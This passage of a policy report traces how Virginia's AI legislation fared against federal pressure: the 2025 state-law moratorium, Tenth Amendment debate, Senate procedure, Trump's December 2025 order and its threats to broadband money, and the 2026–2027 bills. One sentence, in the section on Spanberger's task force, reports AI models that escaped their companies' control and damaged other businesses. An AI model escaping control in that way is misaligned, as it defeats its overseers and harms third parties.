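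Virginia's Republican attorney general, the only official who could have enforced HB 2094, was among 40 attorneys general who in May urged Congress to drop the ban, according to KSL's *AI regulation ban meets opposition from state attorneys general*. Seventeen Republican governors (2025) did the same on 27 June. They praised Trump's "vision of American AI dominance" but would not give up their power to protect their citizens. Youngkin did not sign, though that does not prove he supported the ban. The letter shows that a Republican governor could publicly oppose a federal AI proposal while backing the president, which makes it harder to assume that Youngkin had no choice but to follow Trump's lead in March.

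### The Tenth Amendment argument

Maldonado also suggested on the panel that the ban might violate the Tenth Amendment, which reserves to the states or the people the powers that the Constitution does not give to the federal government. The Supreme Court has held that Congress may regulate private businesses and displace state rules that apply to them, but that the amendment bars it from "commandeering" a state by ordering its government to make or carry out law.

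The Congressional Research Service's *The Supreme Court Bets Against Commandeering* traces the rule through two cases from the 1990s. In *New York v. United States*, the Court rejected a law that made states either take ownership of radioactive waste or adopt certain laws. In *Printz v. United States*, it rejected a requirement that state officers run background checks on handgun buyers. The Court went further in a sports betting case, summarized in Justia's *Murphy v. National Collegiate Athletic Association* (2018). Congress had forbidden states to authorize sports betting, and the Court saw no difference between ordering a state to pass a law and forbidding it to pass one. The Court also held that the provision did not count as preemption, because it gave orders to legislatures and did not regulate private actors.

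The AI ban was also worded as an order to states, and Omer Tene, a partner at the law firm Goodwin, told Bracy that he saw a tension with *Murphy*. Riggs, then a Yale law student, disagreed in *Moratoria After Murphy*. The law that stops states from regulating airline fares is also worded as an order to states, but the Court reads it as giving airlines a right to operate without such rules. Riggs argued that an AI moratorium would likewise give people and companies a right not to face state AI laws, and that the Court had never required Congress to replace the state rules it displaces. He thought a ban without federal rules would be constitutional, though a bad idea.

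In *State Autonomy in AI Governance*, Hung (2026) thought the ban strained the limits of preemption because it would have stopped states from enforcing their AI laws whether or not those laws conflicted with federal ones. But Congress had already barred states from regulating airline fares without requiring such a conflict. Riggs has the better argument on HB 2094, since the bill regulated private developers and deployers, many of whom sell or hire across state lines.

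The Tenth Amendment argument is stronger where a state regulates itself. Alvarez gave the example of a legislature setting rules for how its own judges use AI to draft opinions. Senator Aird's bill on AI in Virginia's government raised a similar issue, though opponents of the ban disagreed about whether the ban covered such laws. Haykel thought rules on agencies' own use of AI would probably survive because they did not regulate interstate commerce, while Cantwell expected the ban to block rules on buying commercial AI.

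### Broadband money and the Senate vote

Senate procedure was a more immediate threat to the ban than the courts. Republicans held 53 seats, short of the 60 votes most bills need to overcome a filibuster, so they were using reconciliation, a process meant for budget matters that needs only a simple majority. Under the Byrd Rule, any senator can challenge a provision that has no real connection to the budget. The Senate parliamentarian advises on whether the provision breaks the rule, and keeping one that does takes 60 votes.

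The House had paired the ban with $500 million for AI in the Commerce Department, and Guthrie said the ban would protect that investment. Inside Global Tech's *Senate Parliamentarian Clears Revised State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Reconciliation Bill* (2025) judged that the House version would probably still have broken the Byrd Rule. On 5 June, Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, the Republican chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, released a version that added $500 million to BEAD, the broadband program, and denied BEAD money to any state that enforced AI laws. The Transparency Coalition's *New version of 10-year state AI law ban tied to broadband funding* (2025) reproduces the text. The House version had been plain preemption, with no funding condition, and Cruz kept a sentence forbidding states to enforce their laws. Alvarez read that sentence as binding even on states that refused the money.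 Cruz also dropped the exception for criminal penalties.

The parliamentarian, Elizabeth MacDonough, approved the provision on 21 June and then reopened her review because senators disagreed about how much money was at stake. Cruz said the condition applied only to the new $500 million. Arnold and Bullock (2025), of the Institute for Law & AI, concluded that a court would most likely apply it to all $42.45 billion in the program. Split evenly among the fifty states, the full amount is about $850 million each, and the new money is $10 million each.

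MacDonough ruled that the ban could stay only if the condition was limited to the new money, according to Axios' *Senate parliamentarian approves revised state AI pause* (2025). This made the ban much weaker. A coalition of over 130 organizations (2025) predicted that many states would decline their share and keep their laws, so state laws would still differ. Under that condition, Virginia could probably have enforced a successor to HB 2094 by giving up a fairly small grant.

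On the last weekend of June, Cruz negotiated a compromise with Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican who wanted to protect her state's law against AI imitations of musicians' voices. They cut the ban to five years and exempted some laws, including ones on child safety, unless they put an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. The coalition replied that laws written to deal with AI burden it by design. The changes would have done little to protect a bill like HB 2094, which applied only to AI and was not about children or artists.

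Blackburn withdrew her support on the evening of 30 June and joined Cantwell in proposing to remove the ban altogether. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to do so after 4 a.m. the next day (Brown and O'Brien, 2025, *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*). Only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted to keep the ban.

Opposition to the ban was weaker than the vote suggests. Cruz voted to remove the ban after his compromise failed, although he said the compromise could have "passed easily" with Blackburn's support and that Trump had called it "a terrific agreement." Alvarez, who opposed the ban, warned against concluding that almost every senator rejected the idea, and blamed the defeat on poor drafting and the reconciliation rules. Virginia remained free to pass and enforce a law like HB 2094, but Trump and Cruz, who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, still wanted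 to stop states from doing so.

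## Threats to federal funding and Virginia's AI bills in 2026

After the Senate rejected the ban in July 2025, the Trump administration threatened states' federal grants to discourage state AI laws. The threat was in place when the General Assembly met in January 2026. Democrats now controlled the legislature and the governorship, so a bill like HB 2094 no longer faced Youngkin's veto, but most AI bills still stalled.

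### The Action Plan and the December order

In his July 2025 AI Action Plan, Trump told agencies to deny AI-related funding to states whose laws undermine the purpose of the money, such as growth in the AI industry, according to Bloomberg Government's *State Efforts to Regulate AI Hiring Pivot After Trump Pushback* (2025). He also raised the possibility that the Federal Communications Commission could preempt state laws. He did not specify which laws were too restrictive. Mackenzie Arnold of the Institute for Law & AI told Bloomberg Government that such a test was "inherently malleable and thus hard to predict."

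Trump was more specific in his executive order of 11 December, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). He singled out only one state law, Colorado's, writing that its ban on algorithmic discrimination might push AI models to give false answers to avoid a "differential treatment or impact" on protected groups. HB 2094 defined algorithmic discrimination in nearly the same words, so it would have been an obvious target if Youngkin had signed it. But Trump's criticism fits HB 2094 poorly, because the bill would have required businesses to use reasonable care, not to produce false outputs.

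The Commerce Department had 90 days to publish a list of existing state AI laws that it considered "onerous." It then had to make states with those laws ineligible for BEAD non-deployment funds, "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law," though they could still receive the money for building internet connections. Trump also told agencies to consider similar conditions on other grants, under which a state might have to promise not to enforce its AI law while it received the money.

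The order also took steps toward preempting state AI laws. Trump told the attorney general to set up a task force to sue states, partly on the ground that existing federal regulations preempted their laws. He gave the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) related tasks, and asked his advisers to draft a bill for Congress.

JCOTS's *Electronic Participation Policy* (2026), the first document in a set of papers for a Virginia legislative commission, includes a timeline of what the administration had done by 6 May 2026.

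| Step in the order | Deadline | Status on 6 May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Justice Department task force to sue states | 10 January | Set up on 9 January |
| Commerce Department list of onerous laws | 11 March | Late |
| Notice on BEAD non-deployment funds | 11 March | Late |
| FTC statement on state laws that alter truthful AI outputs | 11 March | Late |
| FCC proceeding on a federal disclosure standard | 90 days after the Commerce list | Waiting for the list |
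| Proposed federal law | None | Recommendations published on 20 March |

Virginia's legislators adjourned on 14 March without knowing which laws Commerce would call onerous. No state had yet lost BEAD money under the order, so they were responding only to a threat.

### Maldonado's narrower plans

Maldonado had started to narrow her plans before Trump signed the order. "I'm not intimidated, but we also have to be practical," she told Bloomberg Government in September 2025. She suggested concentrating on transparency and disclosure, though she still planned to reintroduce her legislation. She saw little risk in acting before Congress did. She said that if federal law preempted a Virginia law, "then fine," but that it probably would not.

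Her reasoning holds for preemption, where the worst outcome for the state is a law it cannot enforce, but not for a funding condition. A state can lose a grant over a valid law, so passing the law and waiting to see what happens could be expensive.

In November, Democrats won the governorship. Maldonado told the law firm Fisher Phillips (2025) on 14 November that she would bring back a version of HB 2094 that was limited to health care but still covered impact assessments. She planned about a dozen technology bills in all, including some on chatbots and on the use of personal data to train AI.

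According to Fisher Phillips, Maldonado said that federal threats had required state lawmakers to change their approach. She was also cautious because, she said, industry did not have enough people with the skills to audit AI systems. Asked about letting individuals sue, she recalled that the last time Democrats controlled the state government, they quickly passed a lot of legislation and then lost control.

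The week after Trump signed the order, Dogwood's *Trump tries to block AI regulations as Virginia lawmakers eye reforms* (2025) reported that she did not plan to reintroduce the broad bill and wanted targeted changes on which legislators could find "consensus and common ground." She had already described this retreat a month earlier, so the order cannot explain it. The Action Plan and the proposed moratorium are more plausible federal causes, since both came before her first comments about a different approach.

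Legislators in other states were also backing away from broad AI laws. In August 2025, Colorado legislators voted to delay their state's law until June 2026 and try to revise it. They also considered replacing it with a bill that would have made businesses tell people which factors an AI tool had used in rejecting them. Senator James Maroney of Connecticut told Bloomberg Government that even Democratic states that had tried to copy Colorado might settle for narrower bills in 2026. The technology industry had opposed the broad bills throughout, so federal pressure was not the only reason to narrow them.

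### HB 635 and the three conditions

Maldonado introduced HB 635 on 13 January 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Artificial Intelligence Chatbots Act* (2026). The bill would have barred companies from offering companion chatbots, programs that people talk to for company or emotional support, in Virginia unless the chatbots were incapable of certain harmful behavior. Companies would also have had to remind users regularly that they were not talking to a person and have a procedure for responding when a user talked of suicide. HB 635 had little in common with HB 2094, which dealt with decisions about people.

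On 4 February, a House subcommittee recommended delaying the bill until 2027, and the full technology committee carried it over. Cardinal News (2026) reported that Maldonado blamed the "chilling effect of the AI executive order on state actions."

Delegate Cliff Hayes, the Democrat who chaired the committee, had set three conditions for AI bills. A bill could not conflict with Virginia's consumer data protection law. If it cost the state money, the budget had to cover the cost. It also could not put the BEAD money at risk.

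Few bills that would have regulated companies survived. Hayes's committee carried over SB 796, a bill on chatbots and minors from Republican Senator Tara Durant, and SB 586, from Democratic Senator Saddam Salim, which would require health insurers to show how they use AI on claims and stop them from relying on it alone. Of the bills that news reports described, Salim's came closest to the health care version of HB 2094 that Maldonado had planned. Another of Maldonado's bills was HB 668, and the Virginia House of Delegates' *Communications, Technology and Innovation Committee Agenda* (2026) shows that a related Senate bill passed the Senate by 39 to 0 before the House committee carried it over on 2 March.

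Hayes applied the third condition to his own bill, HB 797, which would have created a framework for trusted AI providers. WHRO's *Trump EO impacts new artificial intelligence laws in Virginia* (2026) compared the framework to certification by the Better Business Bureau. Hayes told Radio IQ, the public radio network whose story WHRO carried, that he had turned the bill into a study because of the threat to broadband money. The Virginia General Assembly's *House Bill No. 797* (2026), a replacement text dated 24 February, directed the Joint Commission on Technology and Science (JCOTS) to evaluate whether such a framework was feasible and to report by 1 November.

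The comparison with the Better Business Bureau suggests how cautious Hayes was. Companies choose whether to seek that kind of certification, so it would have been odd for the Commerce Department to call it onerous.

The AI bills that did pass mostly produced advice. Williams Mullen's *General Assembly “Hot Topic” Bills as of the End of the 2026* (2026) lists the HB 797 study and a measure on guidance for AI in schools among those that became law. Delegate Sam Rasoul, a sponsor of the schools bill, told Radio IQ that it fell far short of the mandate he had wanted. "Our goal with this bill is not to encroach on the EO," he said. The order seems to have affected the content of at least one bill that passed, as well as the fate of those that did not.

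### How much money Virginia could have lost

Hayes said at a hearing on 23 February that "over $800 million" was at risk, and later told Radio IQ that the figure was $1.48 billion. The larger figure is Virginia's whole BEAD allocation, which VPM News' *Most artificial intelligence legislation in Virginia was tabled until 2027* (2026) put at close to $1.5 billion based on federal documents.

Trump had threatened only the non-deployment funds, the BEAD money Virginia didn't need to build its connections. Cardinal News cited more than $800 million when describing the threat, and said the money could pay for things like cellular service in areas without coverage. If that was the leftover share, Virginia needed less than about $680 million for connections. Hayes's $1.48 billion therefore overstated the BEAD money at risk, and the $800 million figure is a better measure. Even so, $800 million is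 a large amount to risk for a chatbot law, and about 80 times the roughly $10 million that an average state would have given up under the final version of the Senate's 2025 broadband condition.

Virginia could have lost less money, or none, because Commerce could act only as far as federal law allowed. Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat who helped write the law that created BEAD, told Cardinal News that the threat was a "gross overreach of federal power" and contrary to the program's purpose. A court might have agreed with him, but Virginia would have learned that only by passing a law, losing the money and suing.

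### Whether the order caused the delay

Several people involved in the session said the funding threat affected Virginia's AI bills. VPM News reported that sponsors of the rejected bills mainly cited the order and the broadband money. *Virginia Eyes AI Chatbot Rules as Observable Risks Warrant Action* (Hendrix, 2026) quotes an interview with Kira Allmann, the technology commission's chief policy analyst, who said the threat had "a dramatic chilling effect" on AI legislation in Virginia. Allmann is well placed to know, though she works for a commission that Hayes leads. Governor Abigail Spanberger, the Democrat who succeeded Youngkin, also took the threat seriously. Her office said it was working with sponsors to make sure AI bills accounted for federal actions that put broadband funding at risk.

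Salim told VPM News in February, when the committee carried over his bill, that the concerns were "real," but in the spring he told Cardinal News that legislators were using the order as a "smoke screen" for moving too slowly. He did not believe the bills would have affected the funds, and said the state could have sued if they had. He also argued that the administration was already cutting Virginia's funding whatever the state did.

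Hayes's remarks partly support Salim's complaint. In September 2025, three months before the order, Hayes said Virginia had to be "measured in our approach," according to WVTF's *Virginia legislators take first look at possible AI laws ahead of 2026* (2025). During the session, he told VPM News that many of the bills were premature and not "sound structurally in terms of technology." He also thought Virginia could learn from states that acted first. Some of the bills might have stalled under his other two conditions, or because he thought they were badly drafted.

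But the order seems unlikely to have been a pretext in the case of HB 797. Hayes had written the bill himself and presumably thought it was sound, yet he weakened it and gave the order as his reason.

Party loyalty does not explain the delay either, because Hayes and Spanberger had no political reason to please Trump, and one of the strongest complaints came from a Republican, Durant. She said stories of chatbots harming young people had inspired her bill, and she told Radio IQ that these children could not wait another day.

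Maldonado had hoped that HB 635 would be safe because it dealt with child safety, although it also covered adults. VPM News described child safety as a topic that the order allowed states to regulate. But the order exempted child safety laws only from the preemption that Trump's advisers were to propose to Congress. Its section on BEAD contains no such exception.

The White House called a Utah AI bill "unfixable" in a letter, and the bill died on 6 March, according to a briefing that the Transparency Coalition prepared for JCOTS. Maldonado told VPM News that Utah was a Republican state and that its bill also focused on child safety. She said Virginia's House was weighing "the potential targeting of Virginia."

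Other states took the risk of passing chatbot laws despite the order. JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), published in August, counted 16 that had done so by the end of July. Several had focused on minors because of the child safety exemption. Durant's bill also focused on minors, but it still stalled in Virginia. The order made chatbot laws riskier but still possible, and Virginia's legislators chose how much risk to accept.

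### Spanberger's task force and the plans for 2027

By September 2026 Spanberger was criticizing Washington for doing too little. In *Executive Order 22* (Governor of Virginia, 2026), she created an AI task force and wrote that the federal government "has not met the moment." She cited AI models that had escaped their companies' control and damaged other businesses, and concluded that "states must do more." Soon afterwards she wrote to the leaders of both parties in Congress to ask for federal rules. In her press release, reprinted in *In New Letter, VA Gov. Abigail Spanberger Urges Congress to Act* (lowkell, 2026), she said states were leading "within their more limited areas of jurisdiction."

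Maldonado had made much the same case for HB 2094 in early 2025. But Spanberger's task force put no new duties on employers or lenders, and only the General Assembly could pass a successor to the bill.

The legislature's preparations centered on chatbots. In its August report, JCOTS recommended reintroducing chatbot legislation. It argued that voluntary commitments by social media companies had largely failed, and that if the state waited for conclusive research, it could act too late. It wanted rules on chatbot design and more public information about chatbots' risks. In October, lawmakers approved priorities that included child safety, parental controls and mental health (Thompson, 2026, *Virginia lawmakers hope to change the way we chat with AI bots*).

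A broader law was also possible. JLARC, the legislature's audit commission, had been studying AI in state government and was also instructed to identify other areas that might need state regulation (JLARC, 2026). It presented its recommendations on 13 October. Dickens (2026), in *Report calls for more expertise to regulate AI’s use within state government*, wrote that several lawmakers from Southwest Virginia expected action in the 2027 session. According to Kutner (2026), in *Delegate*, Hayes went further and said that Virginia would regulate AI in 2027. Maldonado had left the House in May, so other legislators would have to take up her proposals.

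### New proposals in Congress

Any AI law that Virginia passes in 2027 could still face preemption. In March 2026, the White House recommended that Congress override state AI laws that impose "undue burdens." States would keep their general laws, including those that prohibit fraud and protect consumers and children. But they could not regulate AI development or unduly burden the use of AI for activities that would be lawful without AI.

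A law like HB 2094 would have been vulnerable on both counts. Its duties on developers come close to regulating AI development. An employer may lawfully reject an applicant without first completing an impact assessment, so a company could argue that requiring one only when the employer uses AI burdens that use. Virginia could reply that the burden was not "undue," a word the White House did not define.

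Members of Congress disagreed about how far to go. Senator Blackburn, who had helped defeat the moratorium in 2025, wrote a bill to put the December order into law. Representative Morgan Griffith, a Virginia Republican, co-sponsored a data privacy bill that would require companies to disclose when they use AI for "consequential decision making." The bill would give a rejected job applicant a federal version of one of the rights in HB 2094, but it would not require HB 2094's impact assessments. In June, Representatives Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, drafted an AI bill with a three-year preemption clause.

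By early December, Trahan had revised her proposal so that it would no longer override stronger state laws. Two other major proposals, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act, would not override them either, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) in the AI policy publication Transformer. All three deal with the most advanced AI models, and none had become law.
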